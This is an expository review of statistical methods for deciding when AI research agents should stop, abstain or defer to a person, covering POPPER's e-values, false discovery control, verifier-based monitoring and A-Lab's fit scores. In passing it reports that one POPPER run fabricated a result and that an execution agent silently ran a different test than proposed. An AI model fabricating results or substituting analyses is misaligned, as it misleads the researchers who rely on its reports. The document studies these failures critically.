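Wald's test requires two exact hypotheses and a formula for the probability of each result under both. A research agent checking a loosely worded claim against several databases has neither. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, an agent built for such claims. POPPER starts from a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein). It looks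 for evidence against the null hypothesis, here that the gene has no such role.

A design agent proposes a measurable consequence of the main hypothesis to test, then criticises and revises its proposal. It receives a description of the available data tables and the results of earlier tests, but not the data it might use next. A relevance checker, another call to a language model, scores how strongly the proposed test bears on the main hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low scores. For a test that passes, an execution agent writes and runs the code, chooses a statistical method and returns a p-value. If it cannot complete the test, POPPER records a failed attempt and moves on.

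POPPER next turns the p-value into an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence against the null hypothesis whose average is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. The formula is

e = k × p^(k − 1),

where k is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. At k = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of p.

| p-value | e-value at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
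| 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 0.0025 | 10.0 |

POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests. Once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and declares the main hypothesis validated. Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the product has to reach 10. While the product is below 10, POPPER keeps designing new tests, up to a maximum number.

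The ZAP70 example took four rounds. The printed values imply k = 0.5, because a p-value of 1 always gives an e-value equal to k.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein physically interact with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity correlate with the activity of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
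| 3 | Do variants that affect ZAP70 activity also affect the pathway in immune cells? | Test failed | None | 2.67 |
| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

Huang and colleagues report a final product of 30.78, which is half of what their p-values give. Counting the failed third test as a p-value of 1 would explain the difference, but their description of POPPER's procedure leaves failed tests out of the product. Both figures are well above 10, so the verdict is the same here, but halving a product of 15 would change it from "validated" to "not validated". Counting failures as p = 1 is the more cautious choice, and a system should state which rule it uses.

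### Why it can stop at any time

An e-value is like the payout from a bet of 1 unit against the null hypothesis. If the null is true and the test is exact, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a payout of k × p^(k − 1) averages exactly 1 and the bet is fair. Multiplying e-values is like staking the whole payout from each bet on the next one. As long as each bet is fair given everything that came before it, no strategy for choosing bets or deciding when to stop can raise the average payout above 1 unit.

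The limit on false positives follows from that average. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 in at most 10% of cases, because a larger share would push the average above 1 even if the quantity were zero in all the others. POPPER can therefore check the product after every test and stop when it passes 10, while keeping the false positive rate to at most 10%.

Wald's ratio has the same property. If the catalyst succeeds half the time, the ratio is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.4 or by 0.6, and these factors average 1, so the ratio is itself an e-value. POPPER's formula replaces it when nobody can write down the probabilities, but discards some evidence. A p-value of 0.05 from a single planned test would reject the null at the 0.1 level, yet it yields an e-value of only 2.2. To reach 10, POPPER needs a p-value of 0.0025 from one test or 0.025 from each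 of two. Each test that finds nothing also reduces the product, by up to half.

Huang and colleagues state three assumptions behind the guarantee:

- **Implication:** if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test must be true as well.
- **Sequential information:** each e-value must average at most 1 under its null hypothesis, given all the data that the agents have already used. The training of the agents must also be independent of the data.
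- **Optional stopping:** the decision to stop may depend only on data already seen.

Software can easily enforce the third assumption. The second is why the design agent cannot look at the data before choosing a test. It is harder to satisfy if two rounds use the same records, because the first result may influence the choice of the second test. The first assumption depends on a language model's judgement about the subject, such as biology or economics, and no calculation in POPPER can verify it.

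### What happened when POPPER ran

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, which covers six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. The gene tests drew on 22 tables with about 85 million records. The researchers randomly shuffled the columns of the data to produce cases in which the null hypothesis was true. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and averaged the results over five runs.

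| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER, false positive rate | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| POPPER, power | 0.638 | 0.580 | 0.591 |
| Fisher's method, false positive rate | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.173 |
| Fisher's method, power | 0.741 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| No relevance checker, false positive rate | 0.134 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| No relevance checker, power | 0.610 | 0.897 | 0.717 |

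POPPER's false positive rates were all close to or below the 0.1 target. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, assumes that they are independent and does not guarantee the target rate when the system chooses when to stop. It detected more of the true effects than POPPER, but its false positive rate was up to three times the target. Coding agents without a rule for combining evidence could be very cautious. ReAct, for example, had no false positives on the two gene sets but detected only 1% and 2% of the true effects.

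Removing the relevance checker raised the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 set from 0.082 to 0.340, even though the formula and the threshold stayed the same. Changing the language model had a larger effect. The rate on that set was 0.78 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and 0.031 with o1, a reasoning model, but power fell to 0.336 with o1. The theorem caps false positives at 10% only under assumptions that the smaller model did not meet.

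Nine biologists and bioinformaticians also worked on 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks, two each. The null hypothesis was true in half of these tasks. POPPER was 9.7 times faster than the participants and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates or power, but this is weak evidence that POPPER matches experts, because someone who made no mistakes on nine null tasks could still have a true false positive rate of 28%. Two of the nine participants also described themselves as beginners in hypothesis testing.

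No one seems to have independently replicated POPPER with newer models. According to *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), POPPER uses only static databases, and nobody has yet deployed it with physical experiments. The models in the original tests all date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant.

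### When the p-value is wrong or answers another question

Huang and colleagues used o1 to sort 128 failed runs by cause and checked 30 of its labels by hand. The most common problem, in 35.9% of the runs, was misinterpreting a p-value or ignoring its context. The test was too weak to address the hypothesis in another 28.1%, did not follow from it in 17.2%, and was carried out incorrectly in 8.6%. Only one run contained a fabricated result.

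One false positive involved the gene RAB39A. The design agent proposed a sensible test of whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead examined variants that affect how active RAB39A is in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not produce interleukin-2. The result was highly significant, but it did not show that RAB39A regulates interleukin-2. The relevance checker could not have caught this substitution, because it reviews the proposal before anyone writes the code. A second check on the finished analysis would be a simple improvement.

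The implication assumption is doubtful even in the ZAP70 example. A gene that is active mainly in immune cells will tend to correlate with interleukin-2 genes across tissues, whether or not it regulates them. So the null hypothesis "no correlation" can be false even when the main null hypothesis is true. Shuffling the columns would remove this correlation along with any real effect, so the false positive rates measured on shuffled data may understate the risk in ordinary data. A single irrelevant test with a p-value of 0.0001 has an e-value of 50, which would validate the hypothesis without any other evidence.

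Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) more recently tested whether agents produce trustworthy p-values, in *Fisher-R1*. Their benchmark contains 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine, each with a dataset and a question but no instruction about which statistical method to use. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached the correct decision in 58.3% of trials but obtained a p-value close to the reference in only 30.5%. In one task, it identified a few extreme values in cancer data but used linear regression anyway, and reported an association that those values had created. A rank-based method found no significant association.

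Miao and colleagues trained their own agent to produce accurate p-values, and it reached 33.0% on the stricter measure. A p-value that differs from the reference can still be valid, since analysts can defend more than one method for the same data. But the differences matter in a system like POPPER. If the reference is 0.01, the benchmark accepts anything from about 0.002 to 0.038, which corresponds to e-values from about 11 down to 2.6. The system would settle the question immediately with an e-value of 11 but would need more tests with 2.6.

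Sargsyan shows how badly a common mistake, treating overlapping splits of the data as independent, can distort a result. An AI system proposed five ways to improve a model that classifies wines. The original test made this mistake with 30 splits, and three of the proposals had p-values below 0.0001. In a valid test on separate data, those three proposals had p-values from 0.125 to 1.0. In a simulation where no proposal made any difference, the faulty type of test falsely detected an improvement 37% of the time at a nominal 5% level, while the valid type did so 4.9% of the time.

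POPPER's formula would convert those tiny p-values into e-values of more than 50, which would amplify the mistake. Sargsyan's remedy is to have fixed software, rather than the language model, choose and run the statistical test. The code that the model writes receives only the data for exploration. Sargsyan also built a sandbox that does not contain the files for the final test, though the main system does not yet use it. The remedy works well when the type of test is known in advance, but it would be much harder to apply to POPPER, whose agents have to invent a different test each round.

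### "Not validated" covers two different results

POPPER has only two outputs, and it labels any hypothesis whose evidence falls short of the threshold "not validated". If the tests have not rejected the null hypothesis, the prompt for the model that writes the final summary requires it to call the hypothesis false rather than just not validated, even if the model would otherwise conclude the opposite.

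POPPER's power of 0.638 on DiscoveryBench means that about 31 of the 86 true hypotheses received a "false" verdict, and about 77 of the 86 null hypotheses did too. Roughly 29% of the "false" verdicts were therefore wrong. That share would be smaller in a set with a smaller proportion of true hypotheses, but the label would still be misleading because it does not distinguish evidence against an effect from a lack of evidence.

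A low product does not help make that distinction. Five tests with p-values of 1 would reduce the product to 0.03, which looks like strong support for the null hypothesis. But five tests with far too little data could produce the same p-values even when the effect is real.

A second test would distinguish between the two results. The first test measures evidence against "no effect", and the second measures evidence against "an effect at least as large as the smallest one that matters". The system multiplies the e-values for each test separately and compares each product with that test's threshold.

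| Evidence against "no effect" | Evidence against "an effect that matters" | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Enough | Not enough | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| Not enough | Enough | Informative null result |
| Enough | Enough | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| Not enough | Not enough | Inconclusive result |

Wald's test already contains a version of this. In the catalyst example, the inverse of the ratio is an e-value against the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 70%. That e-value reaches 10 when the ratio falls to 0.1, which is almost exactly Wald's lower limit.

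Adding the second test to POPPER would be difficult, however. Its hypotheses have no common scale, and it is hard to say what correlation across tissues would be equivalent to a given effect of rare variants. The implication assumption also runs in only one direction. It requires that a gene with no role in interleukin-2 production show no correlation, but a gene with a role might show none either. Even very precise evidence of no correlation would therefore not refute the main hypothesis. To report an informative null, the system would need tests that must show an effect of a certain size if the hypothesis is true.

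POPPER is named after Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to try to refute their own hypotheses. The system instead tries to refute the null hypothesis, so it can only support the scientist's hypothesis or fail to support it. Until someone adds tests that try to refute the scientist's hypothesis, POPPER should report "undecided" when it fails to support that hypothesis, along with the final e-value and a list of the tests that failed.

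### Thousands of hypotheses

A system that limits false positives to 10% for each hypothesis can still produce mostly false discoveries. Suppose it tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 60%. It will validate about 60 of the true hypotheses and 990 of the false ones, so about 94% of its discoveries will be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise caution about treating validated hypotheses as true discoveries.

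The strictest solution, Bonferroni's correction, divides α by the number of hypotheses. With 10,000 hypotheses and an α of 0.1, the product of each hypothesis's e-values would have to reach 100,000. A less demanding goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of a system's claims that are false. Huang and colleagues suggest a method, eBH, which ranks the hypotheses by e-value and sets a threshold that falls as more of them pass together. For 100 hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 1,000, but ten discoveries need only 100 each. The method remains valid even if the e-values depend on one another, which suits an agent whose hypotheses all come from the same data.

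*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eBH on systems that search for patterns in the behaviour of AI models, using the same formula as POPPER to convert p-values. Without statistical control, between 40% and 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false. eBH lowered that rate to about the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

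Part of that loss occurs because eBH requires a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. A system that allows for 200 but tests only 50 has a threshold four times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues therefore designed DISCO, which uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. To keep the guarantee, DISCO gives the part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis only a rough indication of how strong the evidence is, and it stops testing any hypothesis that reaches a preset limit. It made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

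Other methods decide on each hypothesis as it arrives. Sargsyan uses one called LORD, which sets an allowance for error. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and each discovery restores some of it. Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, with a target of 5% false discoveries.

| | Fixed threshold of 0.05 | LORD |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 41% | 1.1% |
| Power | 64% | 29% |
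| True effects found, out of 200 | 128 | 58 |

The fixed threshold produced about 90 false discoveries and LORD fewer than one, but LORD missed 70 true effects that the fixed threshold found. The longer list might suit a system that searches for drug candidates to test in a cheap assay, even though 41% of the list is wrong. The shorter list is clearly better for published findings. In either case, the system should keep the hypotheses that LORD leaves out and mark them as undecided, because 142 of them are true.

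LORD also makes the verdict on one hypothesis depend on what the system tested before it. In Sargsyan's illustration, a p-value of 0.048 does not count as a discovery because the threshold at that point is 0.0025. The budget accounts for the number of attempts because a reader who sees only the discoveries needs to know how many attempts produced them, even though the evidence for that hypothesis would be the same if the system had tested nothing else.

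### Testing the agent's own run

The rules so far monitor evidence about the world, while *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to the agent's own work. It relies on a verifier, a model that scores each step of a run by how likely the final answer is to be correct. These scores can be useful, but a fixed cut-off such as "stop below 0.2" gives no guarantee about how many good runs it will end, especially when the system checks the score after every step.

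E-valuator starts from the null hypothesis that the run will end in a correct answer. After each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. This is Wald's ratio again, but the two sets of probabilities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from a few hundred finished runs with known outcomes. To set the threshold, they take a separate sample of successful runs and use the highest ratio each one reached. If a new run's ratio exceeds the threshold, the system flags the run and can end it early.

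E-valuator limits the share of successful runs that it wrongly flags. If the system abstains whenever a run is flagged, this limits over-abstention. A team more worried about wrong answers can swap the two hypotheses and instead limit the share of failing runs that go unflagged.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematical and general questions with three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, they allowed it to flag up to 40% of successful runs. It flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones. Using the verifier's scores directly flagged 84% of failing runs, but also 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, ending runs early reduced the agent's use of text by 16% but lowered its accuracy from 57% to 49%.

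That is a fairly large sacrifice for the saving, and a research agent would gain more by sending flagged runs to a person. These questions also have known answers, so the results do not show whether a verifier would detect that the data are insufficient to answer a question. If the verifier gives high scores to a fluent analysis of inadequate data, E-valuator cannot detect the problem from those scores.

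Like learning to defer, the method needs a record of similar cases. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues use, setting the threshold requires at least 116 successful runs to limit false alarms to 5%, and at least 765 to limit them to 1%. With fewer runs, the method never flags anything. Someone also has to determine which recorded runs ended in a correct answer.

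## What else can trigger a stop or a human review?

POPPER needs valid p-values, and E-valuator needs a few hundred finished runs with known answers, but many investigations have neither. A system that identifies a crystal from one X-ray pattern, or estimates how widely a group of stars is spread, has to rely on less formal signs of trouble, such as low confidence in its own answer, disagreement between analyses, gaps between a claim and its evidence, failed checks during the work, or a poor fit between a model and a measurement. No theorem limits the errors of a system that relies on these signals, so a team needs to know how each one fails before depending on it.

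### Confidence and the reason for doubt

A developer can ask a language model to state its confidence, or measure that confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. The system can then apply a threshold such as Chow's to either measure.

A low confidence figure does not show whether the system needs more data or better analysis of the data it has. Suppose a team uses two separately built models to estimate the probability that a treatment works. If both estimate 50%, the evidence is probably ambiguous. If one estimates 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but at least one of them is misinterpreting the evidence.

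Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether a single model can make this distinction about its own doubts. They use "data uncertainty" for questions that are ambiguous or lack information needed for a unique answer, and "model uncertainty" for questions that have an answer the model cannot reach without help. Their benchmark has over 3,500 questions. The answerable ones are hard, including olympiad mathematics and questions that normally require a web search, which the models could not use. The unanswerable ones include mathematics problems with essential information missing. For each question, a model could answer, report data uncertainty or report model uncertainty. If it failed an answerable question, it should have reported model uncertainty.

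Ren and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each label, which combines the share of applicable cases that receive the label with the share of its uses that are correct. The table shows some of their results, in percent. The last row is the score of a hypothetical program that always reports data uncertainty.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | F1, data uncertainty | F1, model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
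| Qwen3-8B | Knowledge | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Knowledge | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | Reasoning | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, thinking | Reasoning | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Always "data uncertainty" | Either | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues call Qwen3-8B's score of 69.8 respectable, but it is only about 3 points above the score for blaming the question every time. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering, never correctly identified its own limits on the reasoning questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning leads a model to assume a solution exists, so when it fails, it treats the question as faulty. GPT-5 mini also reasons at length but had the best score for model uncertainty, so this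 doesn't happen to every such model.

A research system with this bias would waste resources by ordering more measurements when the problem was an unsuitable method, and the new data would not reduce its uncertainty. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also omits the most common kind of doubtful evidence in research, a clear question with noisy data. Until somebody tests that case, a system should not rely on a model's own explanation of why it is uncertain. It can check the explanation by analysing the same data in another way. If the answer changes, the analysis is at least part of the problem.

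### Disagreement between defensible analyses

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, arrived at this kind of check after a failed reproduction. Their agents tried to repeat a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way that contain few heavy elements. Every run confirmed the main finding, that these stars are concentrated toward the centre, but none could reproduce the paper's figure for how widely they are spread, about 2.70 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years).

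The paper's description left open which of three definitions of the star sample to use, whether to include the sky close to the plane of the galaxy, and whether to apply a correction to the distances. Together, these choices allow 12 analyses (3 × 2 × 2). Wang and colleagues specified all 12 before running any, and did not use the published value to choose among them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one analysis gave about 2.70.

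The correction matters because the Gaia satellite measures a star's distance through its parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond, so a star 8 kiloparsecs away has a parallax of 0.125. If the instrument reads 0.02 too low, the measured parallax is 0.105, and the star appears to be 9.5 kiloparsecs away.

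A system that ran only one of the twelve analyses could not tell that the others gave different answers. If it runs all twelve, it can check whether the differences affect the decision. If someone only needs to know whether the spread is below 4 kiloparsecs, all twelve analyses agree and the system can answer. If the limit is 3 kiloparsecs, the analyses disagree, and the system should withhold a verdict or refer the question to a human. It can still report that the stars are concentrated toward the centre, since every analysis found this.

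The range can also exaggerate the uncertainty, because the twelve analyses are not equally good. Rix and colleagues had stated the correction, +0.02, in their paper. The agents had read the paper but did not identify the correction as relevant to the calculation until the twelve results showed how much difference it made. One answer from an astronomer could have ruled out the six analyses that omitted it. This would have been a good case for deferral, and the spread of results would have helped the system choose the question. Some disagreement would have remained, because only one of the six corrected analyses matched the published value.

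The opposite mistake is to treat agreement as proof. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of making an error. If five runs made it independently, all five would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. But if the error comes from something the model fails to understand, every run will repeat it, and all five will still be wrong 30% of the time. Repeated runs are useful for finding careless or random errors, but not much help in finding errors that the runs share. Using a different model helps only if it has different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues ran several models, and the agents still missed the relevance of the correction.

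This evidence is limited because the twelve analyses concern one quantity in one paper, and the preprint doesn't identify the models. But the problem seems to be common in astronomy. Wang and colleagues also examined thirteen papers published in *Nature* and found that eleven didn't specify every choice needed to follow a single route from the data to the reported result. A system that stopped at every such choice would rarely finish anything, so it should stop only when the choice changes a conclusion that somebody needs.

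### Checking a claim part by part

When the evidence is text, a system can check whether it supports each part of a claim. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system that works this way:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions that must hold, and marks at least one as critical.
2. A smaller model compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence. It estimates how likely the sentence is to support the condition and how likely it is to contradict it.
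3. The system keeps the highest support score and the highest contradiction score for each condition. It then labels the condition "supported", "contradicted" or "missing", and contradiction takes priority.
4. If any critical condition is contradicted, the system refutes the claim. If all critical conditions are supported, it supports the claim. Otherwise it reports that there is not enough information.
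5. It calculates a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold.

The confidence score is the largest gap between the support and contradiction scores for any critical condition. For example, suppose the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65. The evidence clearly shows that the drug lowers blood pressure (0.95 for support, 0.02 for contradiction) but contains almost nothing about age (0.10 for support, 0.05 for contradiction). The gaps are 0.93 and 0.05, so the confidence is 0.93.

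For a claim, the system would correctly report "not enough information" because one critical condition is missing. But Abdaljalil and colleagues use a looser rule for questions, which allows the answer "yes" if one critical condition is supported and none is contradicted. If the claim were phrased as a question, the system would answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.93, despite having no evidence about older people. Calculating confidence from the smallest gap instead of the largest would catch this, because it would lower the confidence to 0.05.

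Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the system on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered with yes, no or maybe. The table shows the error rate among the answers the system gave, both when it answered everything and when it withheld the 10% or 20% of answers it was least confident in.

| Dataset and language model | Answers all | Answers 90% | Answers 80% |
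|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, range over six models | 59.5–60.5% | 54.9–56.1% | 49.6–50.6% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| PubMedQA, DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| PubMedQA, Llama 3.3 | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| PubMedQA, Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

On SciFact, withholding a fifth of the answers reduced the error rate by about 10 percentage points, but half of the remaining answers were still wrong. On PubMedQA, it raised the error rate slightly for all six models. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that the error rate often halves when the system answers even fewer questions, and they conclude that abstention matters more than the choice of model. Their PubMedQA figures do not support that conclusion when the system answers 80% or 90% of the questions, because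 the best and worst models then differ by about 20 points and abstaining does not help.

When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check on SciFact, the system reported "not enough information" for every claim and scored 100%. This is possible only if that was the correct label for every claim they scored. The error rate of about 60% therefore means that the system supported or refuted about 60% of these claims despite insufficient evidence. Because the test contains no claims that the evidence supports or refutes, it cannot measure how often the system would withhold a verdict unnecessarily.

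Splitting questions into conditions did not improve accuracy. When the system instead checked each PubMedQA question as a whole, accuracy rose from 35% to 55% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55% with Mistral Large. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that the conditions are still useful because they show which part of a claim lacks support. A human reviewer would probably agree, since "no evidence on age" is easier to act on than a low score. But the system should then give the conditions to the reviewer as notes and not use them to decide the answer.

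The smaller model is also a weak point because it was trained on general text, not biomedical papers, and compares a condition with only one sentence at a time. If a paper gives the dose in one sentence and the outcome in another, no single sentence may support a condition that depends on both. This kind of check also does not assess the quality of the experiment behind a sentence. A research agent's own report could easily pass, because it would contain sentences that support its conclusion.

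### Review gates and belief logs

A system can also stop at fixed points in its work and continue only if the results meet set criteria. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes such a system from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab. After an experiment, a separate agent reviews the hypothesis, the plan, the results and the criteria. It doesn't see the reasoning of the agent that did the work, which should make it less likely to accept that agent's assumptions. It returns "pass", "partial" or "fail". After a "partial" or "fail", the system diagnoses the problem, revises the work or runs it again.

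The system then decides whether to continue, revise, scale up or stop. When it stops, it can record the hypothesis as supported, falsified or inconclusive. An inconclusive result is legitimate, so the system does not need to turn it into a success or a failure.

The clearest test of the review involved a program that multiplies two large matrices. The program had to finish within 200 milliseconds, give accurate results and have stable timings, with a standard deviation below 20% of the average over ten runs. The first version was fast and accurate, but its timings were unstable, so the system rejected it and looked for the cause. It found that it had confused processor time with elapsed time. After correcting this, it measured 3.4 milliseconds. The stability requirement exposed a measurement error that the speed target alone would have missed.

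A second test used three public machine-learning competitions, each with a target score.

| Task | Start | Best result | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict who survived the Titanic (accuracy) | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.830 | Scale up |
| Predict house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.2008 | 0.1251 | 0.120 | Revise |
| Identify tweets about real disasters (F1) | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.835 | Stop |

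These decisions compare a single estimate with a target and ignore noise. The Titanic competition provides known outcomes for 891 passengers, so an accuracy of 0.843 has a standard error of about 0.012 and is only about one standard error above the 0.830 target. It is also the best of several attempts on the same data, which tends to inflate it. A gate that required the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed 0.830 would have delayed scaling up until there was more evidence.

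The decision to stop work on the disaster tweets is similarly ambiguous. The system kept this as a negative result because recent changes had brought little improvement. A precise report would say that the changes it tried were not enough and that the target may still have been reachable.

*AutoResearch* also compares the system with four others by counting the problems an audit found in each one's work. The system had 5 problems in an image-retrieval task, compared with 11 to 27 for the others, and 4 in the matrix task, compared with 5 to 8. The system's developers did the audit themselves, and the counts compare whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the separate reviewer. The design allows a run to end as inconclusive, but none of the reported runs did, so the tests do not show whether the system would choose that option at the right time.

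The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol limits when an agent can declare a hypothesis supported or refuted. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the protocol as a permanent log in which the agent records each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence comes from calculations or data analysis, the agent must also certify that the method and the result are trustworthy. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or above and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below. The agent can mark a hypothesis that it cannot test further as "dormant", with a reason.

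Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces prefers, and why. In one, the agent proposed that differences in atomic size and bonding could produce a certain ordering of atoms. It gave this hypothesis a probability of 0.45 and raised that to 0.83 after two tests, which was high enough to record the hypothesis as "supported". The probability of another hypothesis fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the agent recorded it as refuted. A person can look up which evidence changed each probability, which would be hard to find in an ordinary transcript.

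The agent sets these numbers by judgement, because the protocol does not calculate them. By Bayes' rule, moving from 0.45 to 0.83 requires evidence about 6 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The agent does not have to show in the log that its two tests were that strong. Even if they were, their combined likelihood ratio of about 6 would be below the 10 that POPPER requires of its e-values. The agent also certifies its own evidence, so if it misjudges a calculation, it can approve the result and then raise its confidence because of it.

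The results give some reason for concern about premature verdicts. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have chosen its high starting values well, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. Hypotheses that merged earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported", so for many of them the threshold could do little to prevent a premature verdict. Requiring a new test that could lower the probability would be a stronger rule.

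The agent uses "dormant" for hypotheses it cannot test further, but also for ones it has absorbed into a newer version. The label therefore does not always mean inconclusive, and a reader needs the reason attached to each dormant hypothesis to count the open questions correctly.

In the experiments, GPT-5.5 operated the log and brought every hypothesis to one of the three endings. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average over three runs. The experiments do not show that the probabilities are calibrated or that the verdicts are more accurate than those of an agent without the log. Takahara and Mizoguchi propose an independent agent to review the evidence but have not tested one. For now, the protocol is better at helping a person find a doubtful decision than at stopping the agent from making it.

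### Fit scores in an autonomous laboratory

A-Lab shows what can happen when a system relies on a fit score and has no rule for ambiguous results. The laboratory starts with a compound that calculations predict to be stable. Software proposes up to five recipes based on published syntheses. Robots mix and heat the powders and measure the product's X-ray pattern, which other software uses to identify the crystals in the product. If the target makes up more than 50% of the product, A-Lab records a success and stops. Otherwise it tries other ingredients or temperatures.

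*Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* recounts the original 2023 claim that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a 71% success rate. Other scientists, including Leeman and colleagues in *PRX Energy* in 2024, challenged the results. The criticism that led to the correction was about whether X-ray patterns could identify the structures unambiguously and whether the materials were new.

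In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts 36 compounds from 57 targets, or about 63%, without that compound and the four that Szymanski and colleagues found inconclusive on re-analysis. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

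The supplementary material to Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, helps explain why the software did not flag the doubtful cases. After one program proposes which crystals are present, another adjusts their size, proportions and other properties until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. It receives a reward for reducing a misfit score known as Rwp:

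Rwp = √[ Σ w(measured − calculated)² ÷ Σ w(measured)² ]

The sums run over all the points in the pattern, and w gives more weight to the precise ones. A low score means that the proposed structure can explain the pattern, but another structure might explain it equally well, and the program receives no reward for looking for one.

This matters most when two versions of a crystal differ only in how their atoms are arranged. One of A-Lab's targets was an ordered oxide of barium, zirconium and tin, in which zirconium and tin occupy separate positions. A 1996 paper had reported a material with the same composition in which the two metals share the same positions at random. Ordered and disordered versions of a crystal have their strong X-ray peaks in almost the same places, and the weak extra peaks that reveal the order can be hard to see, so the fit score can be nearly the same for both. The supplementary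 material lists many previously reported materials related to the targets as disordered.

The reference patterns add to the uncertainty. When nobody has made a compound before, the software has to calculate its pattern from a predicted structure. Szymanski and colleagues found that these predictions overestimated crystal volume by about 4% on average, and they trained a correction that reduced the average error to 1.78%. A small error in volume shifts the peaks, so a moderate misfit could mean that the product is the wrong compound or that the prediction for the right one is slightly wrong.

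According to the supplementary material, overlapping peaks can make products with many ingredients hard to identify, and another technique may be needed, such as electron microscopy combined with a chemical analysis. A-Lab's planning algorithm continues even when the products are not fully characterised, though less efficiently, according to the same material. A-Lab had a rule for calling a person when equipment failed. If a robot dropped an object or an instrument lost its connection, the task paused until somebody intervened, but an X-ray pattern with two plausible explanations did not trigger a pause.

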